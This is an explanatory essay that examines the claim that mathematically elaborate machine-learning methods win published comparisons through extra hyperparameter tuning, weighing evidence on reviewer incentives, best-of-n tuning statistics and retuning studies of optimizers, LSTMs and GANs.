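# Simple versus mathematically elaborate methods in machine learning, and the problem of tuning

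## The argument and its terms

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs by fitting them to examples, rather than by having a person write out the rules. Much of its academic literature consists of papers that propose a method and report that it scores higher than earlier ones on a shared task. Statisticians and computer scientists have complained for decades that many of these improvements do not last. Some critics blame elaborate methods. They argue that academic publishing rewards complicated methods and impressive mathematics, that such methods have many adjustable settings, and that researchers who keep adjusting them can show an improvement whether or not the method is any better. These critics often recommend favoring simple methods.

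The argument combines several claims that need separate evidence. Distinguishing them requires a few terms, most of which can be introduced with one small example.

### How a method gets its published score

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 images of handwritten digits, each labeled with the correct digit, and wants a neural network to read them. A neural network is a long formula containing thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. The researcher divides the images into a training set of 8,000, a validation set of 1,000 and a test set of 1,000.

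Training sets the weights. The computer takes a handful of training images, measures how wrong the network's answers are, and works out the gradient g, the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error fastest. It then steps the other way:

θ ← θ − ηg

Here θ stands for all the weights, and η, the learning rate, controls the step size. This rule is stochastic gradient descent. In the example it is the baseline, the existing method that a new method has to beat.

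Now pretend that the researcher has just invented momentum, which in fact dates from 1964. Momentum keeps a running total v of past gradients and steps along that total instead:

v ← γv + g, then θ ← θ − ηv

The number γ, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly old gradients fade. Training changes the weights thousands of times but doesn't change η or γ, so the researcher has to choose them. Such a setting is called a hyperparameter, or informally a knob. One complete choice, such as η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, is a configuration. If the researcher allows four learning rates (0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3) and three values of γ (0, 0.5 and 0.9), the twelve possible configurations make up the search space. The tuning budget is the number of configurations the researcher tries before reporting a result, or the computing time this takes.

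To tune the method, the researcher trains the network once per configuration, scores each result on the validation set and keeps the best. The winning configuration's validation score slightly overstates its accuracy, because the researcher picked it for having the highest score. The final comparison therefore uses a separate test set, which should stay untouched until the end. If test accuracy is 94.1% for momentum and 93.2% for the baseline, the researcher reports a gain of 0.9 percentage points. If other groups adopt the same images, split and measure of accuracy, these become a benchmark, and everyone's methods can be ranked together.

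Chance also affects the score. A number called the seed determines the weights' random starting values and the random order of the images, so the same configuration might score 93.7% with another seed. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022), an opinion piece about language-processing research, classifies using a single fixed seed as risky. It surveyed 85 articles and found risky uses of seeds in more than half.

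The word "method" can be ambiguous when papers differ in which settings they tune. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, define an optimizer (a rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights) as the update formula together with the list of settings left open for tuning. By that definition, momentum with γ fixed at 0.9 and momentum with γ free are two different optimizers, so two papers can report conflicting results for "momentum" and both be right.

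### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Reviewers and careers reward elaborate methods.
2. Elaborate methods have more knobs.
3. More knobs let authors raise their scores without a better method. They can tune the new method harder than the baseline, choose among configurations by looking at the test set, or rerun the training and keep the lucky runs.
4. Published gains are therefore overstated.
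5. Simple methods last, so a taste for simplicity predicts progress.

Different people have contributed different parts of this argument. *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, bluntly states the part about reviewers. The post describes the field for readers who worry about risks from AI, and belongs to a sequence called Pragmatic AI Safety, which the researcher Dan Hendrycks co-wrote. It says that reviewers "adversely select for complicated methods" and discourage simple methods that work. It adds that conferences reward theory, which "these days usually is anticorrelated with ultimate impact". The post gives no count of papers for either claim, so both are best read as insiders' impressions. They reflect a view that deep learning advances when researchers tinker, run many experiments and keep what works, often without being able to explain afterwards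 why it worked.

The post explains forgettable papers without mentioning knobs. It says that authors report a gain on one measure while another gets worse, or leave out a dataset on which the method did badly, and reviewers let it through. The post discusses tuning in a passage on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), where it treats the need for a lot of tuning as a sign that the area is immature. The argument that elaborate methods lead to inflated scores because of their knobs comes from other writers.

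In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) write that peer review in the field "places a premium on technical novelty" and that many papers emphasize complex models and fancy mathematics, perhaps to satisfy reviewers. The improvement often comes from something simpler, such as better data preparation or extensive tuning. Their complaint is mainly that new architectures get credit for gains that came from tuning, which can happen even when the new architecture has no more hyperparameters than the old one.

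Premise 2 appears outright in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024), a paper on techniques that highlight which parts of an image drove a network's decision. The paper says that more complicated methods generally have more hyperparameters, but also that they usually give better results, which fits the rest of the argument less well. The statistician Brad Efron used the image of the knob earlier, in a comment printed with Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He described new algorithms as black boxes with "knobs to twiddle", sometimes more knobs than data points. Efron's knobs include the numbers that a program fits for itself, such as a network's weights, so his remark supports premise 2 only loosely.

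### How knobs turn into gains

The digit example shows how premise 3 is supposed to work. Suppose the researcher runs both methods at a learning rate of 0.01, which seems fair. If the gradient g stays about the same for a while, momentum's running total grows towards g + γg + γ²g + …, which equals g/(1 − γ), or 10g when γ = 0.9. Momentum at a learning rate of 0.01 then moves about as fast as plain gradient descent at 0.1. If 0.01 was too slow for plain gradient descent on this network, momentum does better, and the researcher credits the running total with a gain that the baseline might have got from a larger learning rate. Choi and colleagues warn against assuming, as this comparison does, that settings with similar names should take similar values.

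Extra hyperparameters also give a method a built-in advantage. Momentum with γ set to 0 is plain gradient descent, so four of the twelve configurations in the search space are the baseline. With the same seed, the best validation score among the twelve cannot be lower than the best among those four. Choi and colleagues state the general rule that, given enough tuning, a method that contains another as a special case can never do worse on the measure that the researcher tunes for. The comparison is honest if the researcher tries all four baseline configurations, but misleading if they try only one. Readers may not be able to tell which happened because, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, authors can truthfully report that they tuned the baseline even if they searched only a tiny range of values.

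Choosing a configuration by its test-set score tends to inflate that score through chance. If a configuration's true accuracy is 94%, its score on 1,000 test images will typically differ from that by about 0.75 points, which is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,000). If twelve configurations are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 1.2 points too high on average, which is more than the whole gain in the example. Real configurations tend to misclassify the same images, so the true inflation would be smaller. Keeping the best of several seeds inflates the score in the same way.

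A comparison can favour the new method without any bad faith. Efron thought it "easy to inadvertently cheat" by putting less effort into the dull old standard than into the exciting new challenger. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that a researcher may find a favourite method best merely because they know how to get the most out of it. *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (2013) gives two possible sources of bias, greater familiarity with one method and a conflict of interest, as reasons to let a computer choose the hyperparameters. Papers also tend to report more about tuning the proposed method than about tuning the baselines. In the literature on predicting software faults, *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) found that 73% of articles discussed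 tuning the proposed model and none reported the best settings for the baselines. The researchers may have neglected the baselines, or they may only have neglected to write the settings down.

### Where the steps come loose

Efron and Hand conclude, without relying on premise 2, that comparisons favour the new method. Unequal effort is enough to produce this bias. A new method with one setting to tune can beat an old method with five if its inventor spends a month tuning the new method and an afternoon tuning the old one. Even a method with nothing to tune can win because of a lucky random seed. Elaborateness may make the problem worse by giving authors more to adjust, but the problem also affects simple new methods.

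The step from inflated scores to overstated gains (premise 4) also needs a further assumption, because a gain is a difference between two scores. If the researcher picks both methods' configurations on the test set, both scores rise and much of the inflation may cancel. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) report a similar result in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, where selecting on test data biased the scores upward but left the rankings of models essentially unchanged. Treating the methods unequally damages a comparison most.

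A new method can be an improvement even if its reported gain is overstated. Hand argued that much of the progress in classification, the sorting of cases into categories, might be illusory. In a published reply, *Comment*, the statistician Jerome Friedman (2006) agreed that the evidence for new methods was often suspect, and said he habitually ignored the apparent winner of a comparison and looked at how the others ranked. But he denied that Hand's conclusion followed, because practitioners try many methods over the years and find some useful, whatever the quality of the papers that introduced them. This seems logically right, and it means that even a long list of badly tuned baselines cannot show how much the field has advanced.

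Premise 5 is the least connected to the others. Overstated gains for elaborate methods would not by themselves make simple methods last, and people who recommend simplicity give other reasons. John Schulman (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (also circulated as *How To Do Research*), argues that a method that improves only slightly on the baseline needs to be very simple, or nobody will bother to use it. As an illustration, he accepts two lines of code for a 10% improvement and ten lines for a 50% improvement, so on his view a large enough gain justifies added complexity. *Position* (2026), which asks reviewers to give more weight to ideas, values simple algorithms as evidence because they isolate the mechanism of interest. The blogger agarriga, in *Two rules for good research taste*, argues that some older theories require complicated mathematics only because computing was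 once expensive, but that a modern theory that requires it has probably spread because it fascinates clever people, not because it is useful. Only Schulman's reason bears directly on which methods survive. The 2022 post also made forecasts about research directions, which come closer to testing premise 5.

### Four meanings of "simple"

Hand favoured simple methods but conceded that people disagree about which methods are simple. Some would name a weighted sum of measurements, others a small decision tree, and others copying the answer from the most similar known case. In the argument above, "simple" has at least four meanings. A simple method may have few settings to tune, be short to describe, need little mathematics to derive, or need little computation to run. A method can easily be simple in one of these ways and not in another.

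Copying the answer from the k most similar stored cases has one main setting, k, but takes a lot of computing when the collection is large, because the basic form of the method compares every new case with every stored one. Training a hundred networks and averaging their answers can be described in one sentence, but takes a hundred times the computing of a single network. Making a network ten times larger requires no new mathematics, though training it takes much more computing. Nesterov's variant of momentum changes one term in the update, so it is about as short to describe as the original, but proving that it converges at the best possible rate on a certain class of well-behaved functions takes substantial mathematics.

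The other two pairs do not always match. Among techniques for explaining a network's decisions, a method that is short to describe can have more settings than a mathematically elaborate one. One simple technique looks for the smallest region of a picture whose blurring makes the network lose confidence. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) lists five settings for a method of this type. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and its derivation rests on axioms and a line integral. The same paper lists only one setting for it, the number of steps. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* also counts the choice of starting image, which brings the total to two.

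So premise 2 fails if "elaborate" means mathematical. Nesterov's variant has the same two knobs as ordinary momentum despite the stronger theory behind it. Sometimes the mathematics removes a knob altogether. Suppose an analyst has d noisy measurements x of d different quantities, three or more, and wants to improve the estimates by pulling them all towards zero, multiplying each by some factor c. Without a theory, c is a knob, and the analyst would have to tune it on held-out data. A theorem associated with Charles Stein supplies the value instead:

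c = 1 − (d − 2)σ² / ‖x‖²

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, which the analyst must know, and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared measurements. If the noise is normally distributed, this choice has a lower expected total squared error than leaving the measurements alone, whatever the true quantities are. Efron named Stein's shrinkage as one of the few successes of theory in this area. The method can be applied in one line, although proving the result takes some hard mathematics. Muon, a current optimizer that transforms each update using matrix algebra, is another reason not to treat mathematics in itself as a warning sign.

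A paper can also contain mathematics that is not part of its method. Lipton and Steinhardt borrow the word "mathiness" for formal material that impresses readers without supporting a paper's claims. One of their examples is the paper that introduced Adam, an optimizer that scales the step for each weight separately. The paper included a theorem about convex problems, whose error surface has a single valley, but it was mostly about networks without that property, and the proof later turned out to be wrong. Adam performed well anyway, and deleting the theorem would have simplified the paper without changing the method.

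If "elaborate" means having many settings to tune, premise 2 is true by definition and the argument depends on premise 3. But the number of settings is a poor guide to how much tuning can improve a method. *High Per Parameter* (2022) recounts an earlier comparison of standard algorithms in which elastic net was among those that gained most from tuning and random forest gained least. Elastic net is a form of linear regression with two penalty settings. A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees and has about six settings in common software, but its defaults usually work well. The gain from tuning depends on how far the defaults are from the best values and how sharply the score drops as the settings move away from those values.

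A tuning parameter can even make a method simpler. Friedman pointed out that almost all modern classifiers include a regularization parameter, which controls how closely the method may follow its training data. Its settings range from a model that gives the same answer for every case to one that follows fine detail in the data. Many older classifiers offer less of this control, and some fail completely when there are more variables than examples.

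The speed of simple methods also works against the argument. *Old but Gold* (2021), a study of programs that analyse software projects, notes that older, simpler methods run faster, which leaves room for more tuning, and that they can give better results once tuned. If one method trains in a minute and its rival in an hour, twelve hours of computing is enough to try 720 configurations of the first and twelve of the second. Giving both methods equal time therefore lets the faster one try sixty times as many configurations, while testing the same number of configurations for each means the slower one uses sixty times as much computing time.

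## Whether reviewers and careers reward elaborate methods

Premise 1 is a claim about incentives. If reviewers prefer elaborate methods and careers depend on what reviewers accept, researchers have a reason to make their methods more complicated than the problem requires. Most people who make this claim have written and reviewed many papers, so their testimony deserves some weight. A few researchers have also tried to measure what reviewers and readers reward, but they usually counted something simpler to measure than how elaborate a method is.

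### What the critics describe

Lipton and Steinhardt complain that authors present speculation as explanation, fail to work out which part of a new system produced the improvement, use mathematics to impress rather than to clarify, and choose misleading words, such as "thought vectors" for parts of a program. Only the failure to trace improvements and the misuse of mathematics have much to do with elaborate methods, since an author can speculate about a simple method or give it a grandiose name.

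The third habit is mathiness. The economist Paul Romer coined the term for writing that mixes formal and ordinary language so loosely that readers cannot tell which claims the mathematics supports. The theorem in the Adam paper is a blatant case. A subtler one is in a 2014 paper on why networks are hard to train. Training searches an error surface for a low point, and the paper argued that the main obstacle is saddle points, where the surface rises in some directions and falls in others, rather than shallow valleys. As part of the evidence, the paper cited a physics paper on random surfaces and said that in high dimensions all the valleys are likely to be nearly as deep as the deepest one. This sounds like a theorem, but the paper did not cite a specific one, and Lipton and Steinhardt's best guess was that the claim was partly a numerical finding.

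The evidence that reviewers reward mathiness is anecdotal. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations. The colleague did not approve of this but thought that reviewing worked that way. Steinhardt admits that one of his own papers discusses "staged strong Doeblin chains", which had little to do with the algorithm but may have made it look deeper. Both stories show what authors believe reviewers want. Authors who believe this will add equations even if they are wrong about reviewers, so the literature will look much the same either way. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that inexperienced reviewers are the most likely to demand new architectures and to be misled by irrelevant theorems, but they call their whole discussion of causes speculation.

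In *Winner's Curse?*, Sculley, Snoek and colleagues (2018) criticize a different incentive, the pressure in academic publishing for a new method to beat earlier ones on a benchmark. They warn that scores can keep rising while real progress slows. The title refers to auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. This pressure gives researchers a reason to tune their methods hard, but no particular reason to complicate them, because a simple method with the best score also counts as a win. The criticism therefore supports premise 3, about inflated scores, better than premise 1.

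Investors and journalists also shape careers. Lipton, who has worked with investors, says that press coverage of a startup's research sometimes attracts them, and that they have sometimes funded startups on the basis of a single paper. Journalists like descriptions that make a program sound human. These rewards encourage exaggeration but seem unlikely to encourage extra theorems.

### Whether equations impress readers

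*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested whether an equation makes research look better. Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, recruited 200 people with postgraduate degrees through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant rated the quality of two published abstracts from 0 to 100, one from evolutionary anthropology and one from sociology. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random. The sentence presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation and its symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

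| Field of participant's degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it disappears in the first row, where most machine learning reviewers would belong. Ratings in that group varied so much, however, that the true effect there could plausibly be anywhere between about −6 and +3 points. General experience of reading research did not reduce the effect, which was no weaker among people who had read over 100 reports than among those who had read 10 to 100. Training in mathematics may explain the difference between the groups, although Eriksson did not test this.

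The experiment differs from peer review in machine learning. The participants earned 50 cents each, 88% of them had a master's degree rather than a doctorate, and they judged abstracts from other fields. The equation was also meaningless, whereas an irrelevant theorem in a machine learning paper usually makes sense but concerns a slightly different problem. A mathematically trained reader may find that kind of irrelevance harder to spot.

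The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's largest conferences, publishes its reviews online. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, used software to count the equations in ICLR papers and compared the counts with reviewers' scores. Across 8,586 papers from 2025, the rank correlation between the number of equations and the score for contribution was 0.054, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Tables had a slightly stronger correlation with contribution, at 0.093. Across 6,387 papers from 2022 and 2023, the correlations between the number of equations and two scores for novelty were −0.007 and 0.020, neither distinguishable from zero. The paper's summary states that equations also enhance novelty, but these figures do not support that.

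These correlations don't show whether reviewers like equations or whether better papers happen to contain more of them. The counts were also crude, because Jung and colleagues capped each one at ten to limit errors in reading the files. A paper with a hundred equations was therefore recorded as having ten.

Disagreement among reviewers might also hide a stronger preference. In 2014 and again in 2021, the NeurIPS conference, another of the field's largest, had two committees independently review some of the same submissions. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the variance in scores in the 2014 experiment was subjective. Such noise weakens any correlation between scores and features of a paper, but averaging several reviews removes much of it. If half of the variance in each reviewer's score is noise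 and each paper has four reviewers, noise makes up only a fifth of the variance in the average score. A true correlation of 0.060 would then appear as about 0.054. Noisy reviewing is therefore unlikely to be hiding a strong general preference for equations, though the crude counting might hide something.

Acceptance rates by topic give indirect evidence of whether reviewers favor mathematics. Xu and colleagues sorted ICLR papers into topics, though they did not set out to compare mathematical topics with others. In 2026, ICLR accepted 28.5% of all submissions, 34.9% of those on gradient descent and 32.9% of those on bandits (the problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs). Research on both topics relies heavily on theorems, so mathematics might help a paper slightly. But there were only 76 bandit papers, so few that chance could explain their higher rate, and graph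 neural networks, also the subject of much theory, had a rate of just 19.8%. Ten fast-growing topics, such as test-time scaling (letting a language model compute for longer before it answers), averaged 32.5% in 2026 and 40.5% in 2025, when the overall rate was 32.2%. Working on a fashionable topic therefore seems to help a paper at least as much as working on a mathematical one.

### Elaborate wording, and signals that become cheap

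*Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) used 124,615 human reviews of ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025 to study how reviewers respond to elaborate wording. The study mainly measured how heavily an abstract used words of three or more syllables that weren't technical terms in the field. In 2018, a paper one standard deviation above average on this measure scored 0.142 standard deviations higher with reviewers, after adjustment for jargon, length and the variety of sentence lengths. By 2025, the difference had fallen to −0.015, practically zero.

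A decline like this could come from a change in the reviewers or in the papers. To separate the two, Zheng used 81,850 reviews that a language model wrote of ICLR papers, all in early 2025 and with the same prompt. The standards were therefore the same for papers from every year, so a change in the papers alone should have moved the model's figure too. It rose only from 0.080 to 0.082. Zheng also reran the analysis with forty lists of random words in place of the long ones, and none produced a comparable decline. This is good evidence that human reviewers changed, if changes in the papers would have affected human and model reviewers in the same direction.

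Economists have a possible explanation for such a change. A signal is informative when it is hard to produce, so elaborate prose may indicate a careful author if it takes skill and time to write. Once a chatbot can produce it in seconds, a sensible reader should discount it. Zheng finds the decline consistent with this theory but notes that a change of taste would look the same. The timing also complicates the explanation, because the human figure had already dipped to 0.018 in 2020 before recovering to 0.080 in 2022. It was close to zero again for the 2023 conference, whose papers were submitted before ChatGPT came out, and long words became much more common only the following year.

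The reward was small even in 2018, when Zheng's measures of wording together accounted for about 2% of the variation in human scores. By 2025 they accounted for 0.2%. The measures cover only the wording of the abstract, and an author can describe a simple method in long words or a complicated one in short words, so the decline does not show whether reviewers still prefer complicated methods.

The same theory implies that mathematics should lose value as a display of skill or effort, now that AI systems can easily write derivations and proofs. It should keep its value as content, because a correct and relevant theorem is just as useful to the reader if a machine proved it, unlike a long word such as "utilization", which adds nothing to "use". AI also makes it easier to pad a paper with irrelevant theorems, which reviewers then have to spend time checking. We can't tell from these studies whether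 reviewers have begun to discount mathematics. Zheng counted no equations, and Jung and colleagues compared equations with contribution scores for only one year, so neither can show a trend.

### What earns citations

Careers also depend on citations, which come from readers rather than reviewers. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, compared the abstracts of the most-cited and least-cited tenths of NeurIPS papers, ranking papers within each year. They measured Flesch Reading Ease, which is based on word and sentence length and is higher for easier text. The most-cited papers scored 2.1 points higher. Their sentences were 1.24 words shorter on average, which accounts for about 1.3 of those points under the standard formula.

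That is a tiny difference on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 100, and it may have nothing to do with readers preferring easy prose. Well-known research groups might write better abstracts, for example. The average NeurIPS abstract became harder to read between 1987 and 2024, as its score fell from about 24 points to 13, so any reward for clarity has not been enough to stop the decline.

Over eight years, Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers from their published descriptions, without using the original code, and succeeded with 162. In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022), he found that the papers he could reproduce received citations at a higher rate than those he could not. Papers whose authors had released their code also received citations at a higher rate. This suggests that the field rewards work that other people can use, although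 better researchers may both explain their methods more fully and attract more citations.

An earlier analysis, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2021), bears more directly on mathematics. It examined which features of a paper went with faster reproduction. Raff had start and finish dates for 90 of the papers he had reproduced, and he assumed that each failed attempt had taken the average time of 218.8 days. Papers with no equations tended to take longer than papers with a moderate number, up to about five per page. More proofs also went with faster reproduction, up to around one proof for every two pages. These results suggest that the mathematics in these papers was not mostly decoration, since decoration should have made no difference or slowed him down.

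The finding about equations depends on the choice of model. It came from a flexible model that allowed for curved relationships, while a simpler model of the same data showed essentially no effect. Readability had a much clearer effect. In the simpler model, "excellent" readability cut the time to reproduce a paper by a factor of about 4.5, and "low" readability lengthened it by a factor of 3.7. But Raff did all the work and rated every paper's readability himself, so the results may partly reflect which papers suited him.

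### Simple methods that succeeded

Some of the field's best-known methods are simple, which suggests that reviewers do not consistently punish simplicity. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network does not rely too much on any one of them. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which makes very deep networks much easier to train. Each takes only a line or two of code. The paper on residual networks won the best paper award at CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, in 2016, and both methods are among the most cited in the field. Lipton and Steinhardt themselves observe that many of the papers behind deep learning's success were careful experiments. One of these showed that trying hyperparameter values at random works better than trying them in sequence.

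Famous simple methods are weak evidence of how reviewers usually treat simple papers, because they leave out the papers that were rejected and forgotten. A simple method can also appear in a mathematically elaborate paper. Adam takes a few lines of code, but its paper included a convergence theorem, and nobody knows whether reviewers would have accepted the paper without it.

Reviewers can also have good reasons to ask for novelty or theory. Simple ideas are more likely to have occurred to someone before, so it is fair to ask what a paper adds. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, not just the datasets and settings tested, and tuning cannot affect whether it is correct. Asking for theory becomes unreasonable when its assumptions exclude the problem the paper addresses, as they did for Adam.

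A complicated paper may also deserve acceptance because of its results. Lipton and Steinhardt cite the 2012 paper on recognizing images in the ImageNet collection, which helped start the deep learning boom. The paper combined several techniques without testing each one separately, and later researchers found some of them unnecessary. But the experiments were so expensive and the improvement so large that it was perhaps not worth waiting for those tests. A count of accepted complicated papers would include this one, even though its results gave reviewers an excellent reason to accept it.

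### How well the premise holds up

A direct test would give reviewers plain and elaborate versions of the same method and results and compare the scores. None of these studies did that. Eriksson came closest, but the participants most like machine learning reviewers were not impressed by the equation. It is plausible that many authors think reviewers want elaborate methods, but the evidence that reviewers actually reward them is mainly anecdotes and a very weak correlation between equations and scores.

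## How unequal tuning produces an apparent gain

Reviewers generally expect a new method to beat its baseline. An author can unintentionally produce this result by trying many configurations of the new method and few of the baseline.

### The best of n tries

Suppose a researcher picks n configurations at random from a search space and trains a method once with each. Let F(x) be the probability that a single configuration scores x or less. The best of the n scores is x or less only if all of them are, so if the scores are independent:

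P(best score ≤ x) = F(x)ⁿ

Now let the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2. A single configuration scores below 74 about 97.72% of the time. The chance that fifty configurations all score below 74 is 0.9772⁵⁰, or 32%, so the best of fifty usually scores above 74. On average, the best score is 70 with one configuration, 72.3 with five and 74.5 with fifty.

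Two equally good methods can therefore appear 4.5 points apart if one gets fifty tries and the other gets one. With fifty tries against five, the gap is still 2.2 points. The method with fifty tries also wins 91% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution, because each of the 55 configurations is equally likely to be the best and 50 of them belong to that method.

In the earlier digit example, the twelve configurations were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, so the winner's score would tend to fall on new data. Here the configurations differ in quality, so anyone who copies the winning one will get about 74.5 on the same task, less whatever part of the gain came from lucky seeds. But it is a mistake to credit the method with the extra 4.5 points, because fifty tries would have raised the baseline's score by as much.

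Real scores don't follow a normal curve exactly, because they have a ceiling and often a long tail of failed runs. The tries also aren't independent when a researcher tunes by hand, because they choose each configuration based on the last one. The best score still tends to rise quickly over the first few tries and slowly after that. In the example, going from one try to fifty adds 4.5 points, while going from fifty to 500 adds 1.6. Unequal tuning therefore distorts a comparison most when the baseline gets very few tries.

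### Why equal budgets don't settle it

A comparison can be unfair even when both methods get the same number of tries, because some methods are more sensitive to their settings than others. The table shows the expected best score for three methods that all average 70 but have different standard deviations.

| Tries | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
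| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 5 | 71.2 | 72.3 | 73.5 |
| 50 | 72.2 | 74.5 | 76.7 |

After fifty tries each, the most sensitive method reaches 76.7 and the steadiest 72.2. If the most sensitive method averaged 68 instead of 70, it would trail the steadiest by 2 points after one try and lead by 2.5 after fifty, so which method scores higher can depend on the number of tries.

The sensitive method's lead is a real advantage if its best configuration also works on other people's data. The inventor then does fifty training runs once, and each later user needs only one. If each new dataset needs its own search, every user needs fifty runs. A user who can do only one run, and has no guidance on settings, will score 70 on average with either method. But the sensitive method will score below 67 about one time in six, and the steady one about one time in 700.

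*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) gives an example of settings that do not transfer between collections of text. It involves the LSTM, a 1997 design for networks that read text one word at a time while keeping a running memory. Performance was measured by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words among which the model is choosing, so lower is better. An LSTM with settings tuned on one collection, Penn Treebank, reached a perplexity of 76.3 on another, Wikitext-2. Retuning on Wikitext-2 lowered this to 65.9. The improvement of 10.4 points was larger than the 9.7-point gap between the best and worst of the three architectures compared on Wikitext-2.

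Good settings transfer between datasets better for some methods than for others. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train one network to produce images and another to spot the fakes. The researchers found good ranges of settings on a dataset of clothing pictures and reused them on three other datasets. The ranges worked well for one widely used GAN and less well for some others. The best score on one dataset would not show this difference.

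### Extra knobs and the search space

An extra hyperparameter can raise the best score a method can reach, but it also makes that score harder to find. Suppose a configuration is good only if every hyperparameter is in one particular third of its range, and the researcher samples configurations at random. With two hyperparameters, one configuration in nine is good, and fifty tries will almost certainly find one. With four, one in 81 is good, and fifty tries will find one 46% of the time. With six, the chance falls to 7%.

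When methods get equal tuning budgets and every trial is counted, extra hyperparameters can easily be a handicap. Lucic and colleagues agree that methods with fewer hyperparameters have an advantage in such a comparison, and they consider this fair because users face the same difficulty in tuning. This contradicts the simplest version of premise 3, that more hyperparameters mean higher scores. Extra hyperparameters help authors who try more configurations of their own method than of the baseline, or who already know which settings to try.

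Inventors often know where to look. If months of development have taught them the right third of the range for each of four knobs, all fifty of their tries will be good. Someone who searches the full ranges with fifty tries has a 46% chance of finding at least one good setting. A paper could truthfully report fifty tries for each method and still leave out most of the tuning that the new method received. Choi and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own work. They chose each optimizer's search space based on experience and initial experiments, and say that this effort cannot easily be quantified.

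They also suggest that the search space may be the single most important factor behind published rankings of optimizers. Their main example is Adam, whose update is roughly:

θ ← θ − αm / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and α is the learning rate. Dividing by √v gives each weight its own step size. The small number ε prevents division by zero, and most researchers leave it at a default of 10⁻⁸. But if ε is much larger than √v, the divisor is nearly the same for every weight, and Adam behaves like ordinary momentum. The learning rate then has to grow in proportion to ε, so a search that keeps α in its usual range will miss these settings.

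In 2017, Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam did worse than plain gradient descent on every task they tried. They had tuned only the learning rate α and how it declined during training. Choi and colleagues also tuned ε and the other settings, searching over α/ε instead of α, and found that Adam never did worse than momentum or plain gradient descent. Adam has more settings than either of those methods, and it lost in the 2017 comparison because Wilson and colleagues left most of them untuned.

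Researchers disagree about what makes a search space fair. Choi and colleagues, who warn against treating settings with similar names as equivalent, gave each optimizer its own ranges. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, followed the inventors' advice where they could find it and otherwise used similar ranges for similar settings. They argue that if a method needs tuning but lacks good advice on ranges, that is a flaw a benchmark should reflect. Ordinary users can expect results like theirs, while the results of Choi and colleagues are closer to what an expert could get from each method.

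### Earlier comparisons that shrank after retuning

Melis and colleagues set out to check whether newer architectures for language modeling were better than the LSTM. One rival was the recurrent highway network, and another came from an automated search through thousands of designs. They used an automatic tuner, which needed about 1,500 tries for one of the LSTMs, and much the same training setup for all three architectures. These are the perplexities on Penn Treebank for models with 24 to 28 million weights:

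| Architecture | Best earlier result | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design from automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. It improved by 10.7 points, while the highway network improved by only 3.2. Melis and colleagues think this is probably because the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more, which they call nearly unavoidable when developing a model. The new ranking showed that the published one was wrong for models of that kind, but not that the LSTM was the best architecture in general. The three architectures were close on a third dataset, and transformers have since replaced all of them in leading language models.

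Lucic and colleagues tried 100 random configurations for each of seven kinds of GAN. They concluded that most could reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that a "bad" model with a large tuning budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget. Their figures support this better on some datasets than on others. On handwritten digits, the two best models scored 6.7 and 6.8 on a measure of the distance between real and generated images, where lower is better. On photographs of celebrities, the best model scored 30.0, while the original GAN, in its more popular form, scored 55.0. The models did differ, but none was best on every dataset, and the one that did best on celebrities was the worst GAN on digits.

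Schmidt and colleagues ran the largest of these older studies, with 53,760 training runs covering fifteen optimizers and eight tasks. They compared default settings with tuning budgets of 25, 50 and 75 tries. No optimizer won consistently, and Adam remained competitive with its newer rivals. Trying several optimizers with their default settings worked about as well as tuning one of them. The calculation above suggests why. If optimizers are broadly similar, running each one untuned amounts to another try, and the best of fifteen tries will look good regardless of which optimizer produced it.

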